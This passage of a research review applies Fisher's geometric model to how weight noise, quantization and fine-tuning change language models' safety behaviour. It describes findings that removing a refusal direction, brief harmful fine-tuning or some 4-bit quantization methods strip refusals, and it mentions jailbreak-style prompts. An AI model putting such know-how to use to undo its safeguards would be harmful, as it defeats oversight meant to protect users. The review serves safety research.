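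Fisher's model has no counterpart to this width, because its optimum is a single point. Two behaviours can be equally far from a model and still differ greatly in how easily a random change produces them. The three narrowest behaviours were French, the pirate and a grumpy critic, and adding noise did not produce an expert in any of them in any model. These behaviours are closer to character traits than school mathematics is. But the result concerns large gains in behaviours the models did not normally show, so it is only weak evidence about small losses in behaviours they already had.

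### Are the improvements real?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, accept that noise followed by selection and voting improves performance, but dispute that this reveals anything about the weights around a model. A language model writes by scoring every possible next word or word fragment and choosing among the highest. Dufour and colleagues left the weights unchanged and added random numbers to these scores, using the same numbers for every question. They generated many such variants, kept the best 50 and let them vote, as Gan and Isola had done with noisy copies.

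Random output scores worked about as well as noisy weights. On a set of competition mathematics problems, an open model with 7 billion parameters rose from 63.3% to 81.3% with random output scores and to 74.7% with noisy weights. Under Gan and Isola's original procedure, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three. For strong models, voting over repeated answers from the unaltered model achieved much of the gain without any selection.

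This objection weakens the idea of experts hidden in the weights more than it weakens the geometric model, because Fisher's steps take place in the space of traits, and random output scores change behaviour just as noisy weights do. More importantly, many of the apparent improvements did not carry over to new questions. The best single noisy copy gained 11 points on the Countdown questions that Dufour and colleagues used to select it, but only 2.4 points on new ones. On 200 new questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, unselected copies 69.4% and the original model 67.7%.

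The score of the unselected copies fits poorly with Fisher's model, which predicts that random changes do harm on average. The difference from the original is three or four questions out of 200, so it may be chance, but noise at this level did no visible damage on this task.

The objection also applies less directly to the solution densities. Dufour and colleagues showed that noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 acts mostly by shifting the output scores in proportion to the noise. This approximation predicted 90% of the changes in the 7-billion-parameter model's preferred next word at that noise level, but only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured their densities at 0.005, where the noise has more complicated effects, and found the highest densities in a model more than four times as large as any language model that Dufour and colleagues tested. Dufour and colleagues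 also say that useful structure may exist near the original weights, but that the gains don't require it.

### Ceilings and unmeasured behaviour

All these experiments use test scores to judge distance, and a score close to its maximum is a poor guide. Gan and Isola's full search, with 50 selected copies voting, gave these results on GSM8K:

| Model | Original score | Score after search | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
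|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 39.9% | 54.1% | 14.2 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 58.8% | 76.4% | 17.6 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 79.8% | 87.1% | 7.3 | 36% |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 82.9% | 89.5% | 6.6 | 39% |

The two best models gain far fewer points, partly because their scores have less room to rise. The smaller gain looks like the effect of a short distance to the optimum, but as a share of the errors left to correct, it is no smaller than the weakest model's.

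The problem is more serious for safety tests, on which a well-aligned model has little room to improve. Most small changes will not affect its number of failures, and most of the rest will probably increase it. A tester would see the same pattern whether the model was close to its optimum in every respect or only on the kinds of request in the test.

Unmeasured behaviours can make up most of the distance. Suppose a model has 100 equally important traits and a set of tests covers ten of them. The model is perfect on those ten and falls short by 0.3 on each of the other 90. Its squared distance from the optimum is then 90 × 0.3² = 8.1, so d is about 2.8. For a random step of length 0.1, x is about 0.18 and the chance of improvement is 43%. But the ten tested traits are already at their best values, so the tests can only show harm or no change. A tester who relied on them would wrongly conclude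 that the model was at its optimum.

No current model is exactly at d = 0 for alignment. A model there would refuse every harmful request, however well disguised, and no harmless one, and would be honest and useful in every conversation. Developers keep finding failures in released models and correcting them in later versions, which would be impossible at the optimum. In the formula that Batra and colleagues use, every weight change does damage or has no effect, so the formula is best treated as an approximation for behaviours that the model has already mastered.

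The models' distance from the optimum is much harder to determine. Nobody has a list of the traits that matter or a common scale for them, and Fisher's formula requires the distance, d, to be in the same units as the size of a change, r. The experiments with noise could in principle provide an estimate, because the share of small changes that help depends on the ratio of r to d. So far, researchers have measured that share mainly for mathematics and similar skills, and chat models may be much farther from their best on these than on refusing harmful requests.

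### When developer and user have different optima

The distance also depends on whose optimum is used. A developer may want a model to refuse certain medical or security questions that a particular user wants it to answer. In Fisher's geometry, how often the two would disagree about whether a change is an improvement depends on the angle ψ between the lines from the model to their two optima. Across random steps of the same length, the correlation between the changes in squared distance to the two optima is exactly cos ψ, in any number of dimensions. For very small steps, the chance that both parties see an improvement is ½ − ψ/360°.

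| Angle ψ | Improvement for both | For only one | For neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 60° | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90° | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 120° | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 180° | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Larger steps reduce the chance of helping both the developer and the user much faster than the chance of helping just one of them, whether or not the other benefits. At 90° in many dimensions, a step with x = 1 for each party helps the developer and the user 16% of the time each, but helps both only 2.5% of the time.

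The angle between the directions to the developer's and the user's optima depends on how far the model is from both. Suppose that the two optima are a distance of 1 apart and the model is equally far from each. If that distance is 5, the angle is about 11°, and developer and user disagree on only about 6% of very small random changes, because almost any change that improves such a poor model for one of them also improves it for the other. If the distance is 0.6, the angle is about 113° and they disagree on about 63% of such changes. The same difference between their optima therefore causes disagreement about many more changes as the model gets better.

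## Size of the change

Fisher's model predicts that a very small random change improves an aligned model almost half the time, and that the odds of improvement fall steadily as the change grows. Researchers can test this by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a model's weights and measuring the attack success rate at each level.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, ran such scans on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. For each model, they drew a random direction in weight space and rescaled each layer's part of it to the same length as that layer's weights. They then added α times this direction to the model's weights. At α = 0.1, the noise in each layer is a tenth as large as the layer's weights. Without the rescaling, the same noise could overwhelm a layer with small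 weights and hardly affect one with large weights.

A one-dimensional scan moves backwards and forwards along one random direction. A two-dimensional scan combines two nearly perpendicular directions and produces a surface instead of a curve. At each point, Peng and colleagues gave the noisy model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

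In all four models, the attack success rate stayed near its original level for small α and then rose almost like a step. Peng and colleagues called the flat region a "safety basin". The shape was similar when they judged the answers with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and when they used a different set of requests. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter version.

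They summarised each scan in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate) for α between −0.5 and 0.5

The average leaves out points where the attack success rate is 100%. Peng and colleagues used three random directions per model, after finding that three gave nearly the same result as eight. Llama 3's VISAGE score was 90.4, Llama 2's 85.3, Mistral's 82.0 and Vicuna's 77.4. The unaltered models complied with 0.2% to 2.5% of AdvBench requests, so VISAGE separates models that an ordinary test hardly distinguishes.

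Because VISAGE omits these points, it measures the depth of a basin better than its width. A model that refused everything inside its basin and nothing outside would score 100 however narrow the basin was. Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, averaged over 100 directions and obtained scores of 78.5 for Qwen2.5 and 67.7 for Llama 3.1, but they chose the range of α separately for each model.

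The steep part of the curve also mixes two kinds of failure. When α was above 0.4 or below −0.4, Llama 2 wrote disconnected fragments, which count as successful attacks because they contain no refusal phrases. Genuine failures occurred at smaller changes. At α = −0.25 along one direction, Llama 2 wrote fluent instructions for creating computer viruses, while at α = 0.25 it still refused. These two changes are the same size, so the distance to the edge of the basin also depends on direction.

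### Flat regions and gradual declines

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and programming as well as safety. They added noise with the same standard deviation to every weight, without rescaling by layer. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters kept a perfect safety score up to noise of 0.001, and its mathematics and general knowledge scores did not change at all up to 0.0015. Its programming score fell as follows:

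| Noise per weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 11% | 0% |

Larger models tolerated more noise. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had hardly any flat region, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. This supports the idea that Gan and Isola's fixed noise was a much bigger step for their smallest model than for their largest.

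Chen and colleagues also checked whether a noisy model's answers inside the basin keep the same wording or only the same meaning. They made nine noisy copies of Qwen2.5, asked each for a plan to hack into a government database, and always took the most probable next word, so that only the noise could change the answer. All nine refused, but in different words. One copy declined in a single short sentence, and another offered advice on cybersecurity instead.

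The test used only one request. Its noise level of 0.01 is also puzzling, because noise of 0.006 had already reduced the programming score to zero in the other experiment. The two experiments may use different scales.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found no flat region. They tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, and scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier, with Llama Guard 3, and by looking for refusal phrases. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

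| Change to Llama 3 | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Noise level 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Noise level 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Noise level 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |

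The last three columns give attack success rates. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety alignment is fragile under simple perturbations, whereas Peng and colleagues describe it as robust within its basin. They probably disagree largely because they used different amounts of noise and measured differently.

The three studies measure noise in different units. Peng and colleagues' α is relative to each layer, so if a layer's weights are typically about 0.02, α = 0.25 means noise of about 0.005 per weight. Liu and colleagues' levels of 1 to 2 can't be standard deviations in the same units as Chen and colleagues', because the noise would then be far larger than the weights. Perplexity is a better guide to how much Liu and colleagues changed the model. Their lowest noise level raised perplexity by 26%, so they may have started near the edge of a flat region or beyond it.

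Liu and colleagues' test was also more sensitive. Their unaltered Llama 3 complied with roughly a tenth of the requests, so some of its refusals were probably weak. The lowest noise level raised the attack success rate by three or four percentage points. The same increase in Peng and colleagues' scans would be about three requests out of 80, which is hard to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%.

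At high noise, the result depends heavily on the scorer. Noise level 2 lowered the attack success rate of Qwen2, another 7-billion-parameter model, from 29.7% to 24.9% according to the HarmBench classifier, but raised it from 30.7% to 39.0% according to Llama Guard 3. Storing both weights and activations in 4 bits broke Qwen2, raising its perplexity from 7.6 to over 3,000. The attack success rate was then 0% according to the HarmBench classifier, 72% according to Llama Guard 3 and 100% when scored by refusal phrases. A scan that continues until the model breaks can therefore show either a steep loss of safety or apparently perfect safety, depending on the scorer.

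### Quantization

The most common small change to a finished model is quantization, which stores its weights at lower precision to save memory. At 4 bits, each weight takes one of sixteen values. The rounding errors resemble noise, but they are fixed by the weights and the rounding method.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether this pattern matters, using three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The control was an 8-bit version, which predicted text almost exactly as well as the original, but 65% to 93% of its replies to harmful requests differed in wording. Its judged compliance changed on 3% to 10% of the requests, in both directions, and the overall rate hardly moved. These results are evidence that small changes can alter what a model writes while hardly changing how often it refuses. They are much broader than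 Chen and colleagues' evidence, which came from a single request.

At 4 bits, Kaya found that Qwen2.5 continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%, when the test supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. Llama 3.2 shifted the other way on prompts designed to get around safety training, complying 34.8% of the time, down from 45.0%. However, it also refused more harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, so it may not have moved closer to its optimum.

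Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random noise of the same size, or shuffled them among the weights. The noise and the shuffled errors moved the rate by up to several percentage points in either direction, with an average close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift, and behaviour changed almost linearly as Kaya multiplied the errors by factors from −1 to 2.

Of the safety measurements, the compliance rates in Kaya's experiments most closely match Fisher's small steps. When r is small compared with the distance d, the term 2dr cos θ usually dominates the change in squared distance. This term grows in proportion to r, changes sign when the step reverses, and averages to zero over random directions. The compliance rates behaved in the same way, although they are only a proxy for distance.

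*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much larger effects in tests of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The 4- to 8-bit formats from the program llama.cpp changed the judged refusal rate by less than three percentage points, but two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, changed it by up to 57 points. These two methods reduced the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2's refusals of direct harmful requests by more than 20 points, whereas the same model became more cautious in Kaya's test.

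The studies used different rounding methods and requests, so these results need not conflict. Both studies found little effect from llama.cpp's usual 4-bit format. Earlier findings were also mixed, and *Silent Alarm* (2026) and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cite cases in which moderate quantization made models safer. The number of bits is a poor measure of step size, and even the exact size of the rounding error does not determine whether refusals rise or fall.

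### Whether safety fails before general ability

Random noise does not damage safety and other abilities in a consistent order. In Chen and colleagues' scans of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the safety basin was as wide as the basin for general knowledge, and programming failed before safety. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the one for general knowledge. Peng and colleagues' examples from Llama 2 show both orders along a single line. At α = −0.25, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly but helped with the viruses. At α = 0.25, it refused to help with them but said the arithmetic problem was unclear.

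Peng and colleagues concluded that only safety has a basin, because scores on three subjects changed gradually with noise and two of them peaked slightly away from the original weights. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. They argue that measures based on the probability a model gives to the right answer change smoothly, whereas basins appear when each written answer is marked right or wrong. A fair comparison of safety and ability needs the same kind of score for both.

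Quantization more often damages safety before answer quality. Kadadekar found nine combinations of model and format in which answer quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, with the largest drop in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 quantized with GPTQ. In Liu and colleagues' test, storing Llama 3's weights in 4 bits roughly doubled its attack success rate but raised perplexity by only 9%. Random noise at level 1 raised perplexity by 26% but harmed safety less.

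### Fisher's curve and the observed curve

A flat start doesn't by itself contradict Fisher's model. If a score behaves like the fitness W = exp(−d²/2), random noise of size r near the optimum multiplies it by about exp(−r²/2) on average. Noise of r = 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.5%, which no test in these studies could detect.

The sudden fall is harder to explain. In this formula, doubling the noise quadruples the loss in the logarithm of the score. Qwen2.5's programming score fell from 88% to 80% at noise of 0.003, so the formula predicts about 60% at 0.006, but the actual score was zero. The scans on AdvBench also show almost no improvements, although Fisher's model predicts that nearly half of very small changes help.

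One possible reason is that most directions in weight space have no effect on behaviour. Biologists call mutations with no effect on fitness neutral, and most of the insertions in Couce and colleagues' bacteria seemed to be neutral. Neutral directions would make a given amount of noise a much smaller step in trait space. But if the step still grows in proportion to the noise, neutral directions only stretch the curve and can't create a sharp edge. The noise also affects wording, as the 8-bit models show.

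Refusal is also a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose each request has a margin, the amount by which the model favours refusing over complying. Noise can reduce the margin a great deal before the answer changes. But if noise only shifted margins up or down at random, at most half of the refusals would fail, because the other half would get stronger. For nearly 100% of refusals to fail, the noise must also reduce margins on average.

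Fisher's model provides such a reduction, because a random step of size r does r² of harm on average. For example, suppose that a refusal has a margin of 3, and that noise of size r lowers it by r² on average, with a standard deviation of r. Almost no refusals fail at r = 0.5. About 2% fail at r = 1, 31% at 1.5, 69% at 2 and 98% at 3. A smooth decline in the margin can therefore produce a failure rate that stays near zero at first and then rises steeply. Kaya cites evidence of shrinking margins from a study by Wu and colleagues of sixteen quantized models, though rounding errors may not affect margins in the same way as random noise.

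The starting score can also hide improvements, because a model that refuses 99.8% of requests has almost no room to improve. Peng and colleagues found improvements when they started from a worse score. Four of six specially designed prompts succeeded against the original Llama 2, and some noisy copies resisted them much better. Vicuna also had safer neighbours when it was run without its usual system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Six prompts is a very small sample, but Kaya's random changes also both raised and lowered rates from a starting point well above zero.

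Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by measuring the margin directly, as the log-probability of a refusing opening minus that of a complying one. They would measure it for each request at many noise levels and in many random directions. They would need some requests that the original model nearly always refuses and others that it refuses about half the time.

- If most directions are neutral, margins should hardly move inside the basin.
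- If a threshold hides the changes, margins should start to move at the smallest noise levels, even on requests where the model still always refuses.
- If the starting score hides improvements, the refusal rate on borderline requests should move both ways while the rate on easy ones stays flat.

The available evidence favours the threshold and the starting score over neutrality as explanations. Chen and colleagues found a smooth curve when they scored Qwen2.5 by likelihood. Kaya cites a comparison by Razan and Shivam in which the refusals that failed under 4-bit rounding were those with the smallest margins. Neither study measured margins across the full range of noise.

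### From weight distance to behavioural distance

Fisher's r is a distance in trait space, and the length of a change in the weights is a poor substitute for it. The basin of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ends at noise of 0.003 per weight, about 251 units from the original model. Chen and colleagues found that the official long-context version is 152 units away, and that safety held in that direction as far as the edge of the basin. Ten steps of training on harmful requests moved the weights by only 0.071 units, yet safety collapsed quickly along that direction. *AsFT* (2025) reports that tolerance differs along other trained directions as well.

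A better measure of r would compare what the two models write, which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does using their next-word probabilities. If the original model gives each possible next word a probability p and the changed model gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all the words. It is zero if the models agree exactly, and averaging it over many prompts gives one number for the whole change. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes testing its advantage over weight distance directly by changing a model's weights by the same distance in two directions, one along the slope of its training objective and one perpendicular to it, and comparing the divergences.

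For a small change δ, the divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ, the formula with the Fisher information matrix F that Batra and colleagues use for damage to aligned behaviour. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) derives this for changes to a model's input, and the same expansion works for its weights. The first-order term disappears because the probabilities must always add to 1. The divergence therefore grows with the square of the change, and its square root behaves like a distance:

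r = √(2 × KL)

If every weight receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the average divergence is about ½σ² times the sum of F's diagonal entries. Doubling σ doubles r, and noise in neutral directions adds nothing to r.

Bach and colleagues' results show how well this measure tracks safety. They fine-tuned two models on harmless examples that had large gradients (those that push the weights hardest), had moderate gradients, or were chosen at random, then measured the divergence from the original aligned model.

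| Model | Examples | KL | r | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Moderate gradient | 0.17 | 0.58 | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | Random | 0.23 | 0.68 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | Large gradient | 0.25 | 0.71 | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | Moderate gradient | 0.06 | 0.35 | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | Random | 0.11 | 0.47 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | Large gradient | 0.14 | 0.53 | 15.1% |

Within each model, fine-tunes with a larger r had a higher attack success rate. This relationship did not hold across models, since Llama 3.1 at r = 0.53 was much less safe than Qwen2.5 at r = 0.58. Three fine-tunes per model are too few to establish a general relationship, but the results suggest that r needs a separate scale for each model.

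KL divergence also counts changes that don't matter for alignment, such as a reworded refusal, and it can miss important ones if the prompts are badly chosen. When Kaya applied half of the real rounding error to Llama 3.2, the likelihood it gave to harmless replies hardly changed, but its rate of compliance with prompts designed to get around its training fell by 5.8 percentage points. To be useful for safety, r would therefore have to include the opening words of replies to borderline requests. KL divergence also depends on which model comes first in the formula. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) compares models using KL divergence in both orders, which removes this asymmetry.

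Measuring r perfectly would still not give the distance to the optimum, d, because nobody has the output probabilities of a perfectly aligned model. Researchers could calculate d from the share of changes that help, but only if they knew the number of dimensions, n. For example, if 31% of changes with r = 0.1 were improvements, d would be 0.1√n by Fisher's formula, which equals 1 when n is 100 and 10 when n is 10,000.

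## Number of independent dimensions

The number of dimensions, n, cannot be the number of weights in a language model. For a model with 7 billion weights, √n is about 84,000. A random step of 1% of the distance to the optimum would give x ≈ 420 in Fisher's formula, so it would almost never help. Even a 16% chance of improvement would require a step about 42,000 times shorter than that distance. Yet Gan and Isola found measurable improvements among a few hundred copies of a model with noise added to the weights.

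The parameter n is the number of independent effects on behaviour. In *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach*, Tenaillon, Silander and colleagues (2007) give two conditions for a trait to count as a dimension: selection must act on it, and some mutation must be able to change it without changing the others. How tightly an enzyme binds the molecule it acts on and how fast it works are a single trait if every mutation that alters one also alters the other. Similarly, refusing to help with burglary and refusing to help with car theft are one trait if every change to a model's weights shifts both together.

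### Effective dimension

Real traits are usually neither fully independent nor equally important. Martin and Lenormand (2006), in *A General Multivariate Extension of Fisher's Geometrical Model*, let the traits interact and found that mutations then have the same effects as they would with a much smaller number (the effective dimension) of independent traits.

Suppose that the loss near the optimum is ½Σλᵢzᵢ², where zᵢ is the error in direction i and the curvature λᵢ measures how steeply the loss rises in that direction. Random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, starting from the optimum, increases the loss by ½σ²Σλᵢ on average, with a variance of ½σ⁴Σλᵢ². The square of the average divided by the variance is therefore (Σλᵢ)²/(2Σλᵢ²). With n equal curvatures this ratio is n/2, so the number of equal directions that would give the same relative spread is

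nₑ = (Σλᵢ)² ÷ Σλᵢ²

For example, if ten directions have curvature 1 and a million have curvature 0.000001, the curvatures add up to 11 and their squares to just over 10, so nₑ is 121/10, or about 12. The million nearly flat directions together add only about two to the effective dimension.

Nearly flat directions can still raise the effective dimension if there are enough of them. With a billion directions of curvature 0.000001 instead of a million, the curvatures add up to 1,010 and nₑ is about 102,000. Finding a few steep directions in a language model therefore doesn't prove that its effective dimension is low. The total curvature of all the other directions also has to be small.

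### Estimates from biology

Tenaillon and colleagues inferred the dimension of two viruses from how badly small populations do. The more traits selection has to maintain, the lower the fitness at which a small population settles. In their version of Fisher's model, a population of effective size N settles at this fraction of the maximum fitness:

(1 − 1/(2N − 1))^(n/Q)

Fitness falls with distance d as exp(−d^Q). When n/Q = 45, a population of 15 settles at 21% of maximum fitness and a population of 1,250 at 98%. When n/Q = 10, the population of 15 settles at 70%.

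The best-fitting number of dimensions for φX174, the virus that Silander and colleagues studied, was 45, with a 95% confidence interval of 42 to 49. For vesicular stomatitis virus (VSV), it was 10, with an interval of 8 to 12. VSV's genome is twice as long as φX174's but has five genes rather than eleven. If the number of weights is as poor a guide to the number of dimensions as genome length is, a larger language model need not have more dimensions.

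The narrow intervals exclude uncertainty about the model. Tenaillon and colleagues took Q to be 1 because mutations had similar effects at high and low fitness. If Q were 2, as in the common form W = exp(−d²/2), the same data would imply 90 dimensions for φX174.

Martin and Lenormand used the distribution of mutational effects instead and got much lower estimates. Tenaillon and colleagues report these as 0.21 for *E. coli*, 1.07 for VSV, 1 to 2 for yeast, and 2 to 3 for fruit flies and nematode worms. The two methods' estimates for VSV differ about ninefold. Tenaillon and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including errors in the underlying data (one measurement of the average effect of a VSV mutation was 70 times another), neutral mutations, and traits that fall into separate modules.

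An estimate of 0.21 is too low to be a count of traits or to result from unequal curvatures alone, because nₑ is never below 1. Something else must be making the effects more uneven, such as large differences in the size of mutations.

The latest comparison has the same difficulty. In *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals*, Lin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) inferred the effects of mutations from DNA differences within 11 species and subspecies, using the fact that harmful variants stay rare. They estimated that 22% to 47% of protein-changing mutations in mammals reduce fitness by at least 1%, compared with at most 5.4% in insects and birds. They see this as support for Fisher's model, in which mutations do more harm in complex organisms.

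But when Lin and colleagues fitted the model, they estimated that each mutation affected only 0.17 to 0.60 traits in mammals and 0.49 to 4.5 in insects and birds. In the fit, mutations were more harmful in mammals because they had a larger effect per trait. The estimated number of traits affected and the effect per trait were strongly negatively correlated across species, possibly because the method has trouble separating them. The comparison is weak evidence about the number of dimensions in each group of animals, although it is good evidence that mutational effects differ between groups.

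*The geometry and genetics of hybridization* (Schneemann, De Sanctis et al., 2020) recommends treating n as a parameter of the distribution of effects, without trying to match each dimension to a real trait. This approach suits language models too. Researchers could estimate n from how scores vary among copies of a model with added noise, but the estimate would apply only to the kind of noise and set of scores used.

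### Steep and flat directions in language models

Early evidence that fine-tuning needs few dimensions came from work on "intrinsic dimension". In 2020, Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa by adjusting only 200 numbers, which a fixed random projection spread over all its weights. This achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of recognising paraphrases. They also found that larger models tended to need fewer adjustable numbers.

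More recent evidence comes from evolution strategies, a way to fine-tune a model without calculating the slope of its loss. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) describes the method for large language models. In each round, a program makes about 30 noisy copies of the model, which is surprisingly few for a space with billions of dimensions. It then scores each copy and adds that copy's noise to the original weights in proportion to its score.

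In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues address this puzzle by proposing that a small set of steep directions determines most of the improvement, while the loss hardly changes along the others. Two noisy copies can then differ in almost every weight and still improve the model equally, because their noise is similar in the steep directions. If a tenth of random draws are good in those directions, at least one of 30 draws will be good 96% of the time, however many weights the model has.

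They tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, using school mathematics, science questions and commonsense puzzles. For each model, task and noise level, they scored 240 noisy copies and calculated the expected improvement from the best of N copies. When the noise was small enough, this improvement rose quickly with N and then levelled off at about 30 to 40 copies. Larger models didn't need more copies.

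The levelling off is weak evidence for few dimensions, because sampling more candidates gives diminishing returns in a space of any dimension. The expected best of N draws from a bell curve is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for N = 10, 2.0 for N = 30 and 2.5 for N = 100. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such diminishing returns are general. Fisher's model also predicts that nearly half of very small steps help, whatever the number of dimensions.

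Comparing model sizes is more informative. If every weight were an equally important dimension, the same noise per weight would make x about 14 times larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 0.5-billion one at the same distance from the optimum. Improvements would then be much harder to find in the larger model. Liang and colleagues did not observe this, which suggests that the effective dimension grows more slowly than the number of weights. They didn't measure the full set of curvatures, so their result doesn't give a value for nₑ.

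### Why the reward rises and then falls

Liang and colleagues use the same picture to explain why reward can fall during long training runs. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 100 mathematics problems with a constant amount of noise. The reward rose quickly, peaked and then declined, even though they measured it on the training problems. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, showed a similar pattern.

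In their explanation, each round multiplies the error in direction i by 1 − αλᵢ, where α is the step size, and then adds random noise. Errors in steep directions disappear quickly, which raises the reward. In flat directions the correction is weak, so noise builds up over many rounds. The reward peaks when training has removed most of the steep errors and the flat ones are still growing. This happens only if the flat directions start closer to their best values than the noise eventually leaves them.

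The simulated example had 128 directions, 16 with curvature 1 and 112 flatter ones with curvature 0.05. In the long run, noise adds almost the same loss in each direction, about ασ²/(4N), because errors in the flatter directions are corrected more weakly and grow larger. The flatter directions therefore account for about seven eighths of the final loss. Using more copies per round or less noise reduces this loss.

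The effective dimension depends on the length of the process. For a single random change to this simulated model, the formula for nₑ gives about 29. After many noisy rounds, all 128 directions contribute almost equally to the final loss. A language model could tolerate one random change well because most directions are nearly flat, but still deteriorate over many changes because of those same directions.

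### Progress without better copies

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares two authors with Liang and colleagues' paper, found that the method doesn't need any copies that do better than the current model. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, with 30 noisy copies per round. At first, many copies did better than the current model. Partway through training, nearly all of them did worse, yet the model continued to improve.

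Fisher's model predicts this loss of good copies as d shrinks. Training can continue because random noise in so many dimensions always has nearly the same length, so the average harm is about the same for all copies. The remaining differences between their scores show which directions are better. Averaging the copies' noise, weighted by score, keeps the useful movement and cancels part of the rest. Moving a short way towards the best copy alone also worked, but less well.

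The cancellation is far from complete. Dailey and colleagues calculate that with 30 copies, each update moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. This movement reduces the expected gain by α²Σλᵢ/(2N), which depends on the total curvature and not directly on the number of weights. On this account, 30 copies are enough because the reduction is already small compared with the gain, and more copies would add little.

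*Hyper-ES* (2026) treats the same geometry as a defect. It argues that all the random copies are likely to be nearly perpendicular to the best direction, so differences in their scores don't mean that the search has found a good direction, and that repeated irrelevant movement can take the model far from its starting point. It proposes searching only a small subspace built from directions known to reduce the loss. Dailey and colleagues' results show that this restriction isn't necessary for progress, though it may make progress more efficient.

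Dailey and colleagues' formulas also imply a lower limit on the effective dimension. If the loss is quadratic, the average harm from noise can't exceed √(nₑ/2) times the standard deviation of the scores. Late in the Sudoku run, the noisy copies scored several standard deviations below the original. If the gap was three standard deviations, nₑ was at least 18. This limit applies to Sudoku scores, and the one for alignment could be quite different.

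### How many dimensions alignment has

Most of the evidence on alignment comes from studies of models' internal activity. In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in this activity controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. They found each direction by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

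Later studies found more than one direction for refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues used optimisation to find several directions that control refusal independently. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) describes one dominant direction for refusal in Llama 3 and several weaker ones linked to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, which people often use to get around safety training.

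These findings are compatible, because one direction can be enough to switch refusal on or off even if others also affect it. A dominant direction with several weaker ones would give refusal an effective dimension only slightly above one. But a direction in internal activity is a way to control behaviour, whereas Fisher's n counts the independent ways in which changes to the weights can alter behaviour. A fine-tune could leave the refusal direction intact and still stop the model from recognising one kind of harmful request. The low-rank curvature reported in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* is closer to a measure of n because it concerns the weights.

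Alignment also includes much more than refusal. *Persona Vectors*, published in 2025, identifies separate directions for malice, flattery and inventing facts in two open models. These behaviours were not fully independent, since training on flawed mathematics could make a model more malicious. Broad misalignment after training on insecure code is another example of behaviours changing together. However, Gröger and colleagues' nine behaviours differed greatly in how easily noise could produce them, which would be surprising if a single trait controlled them all.

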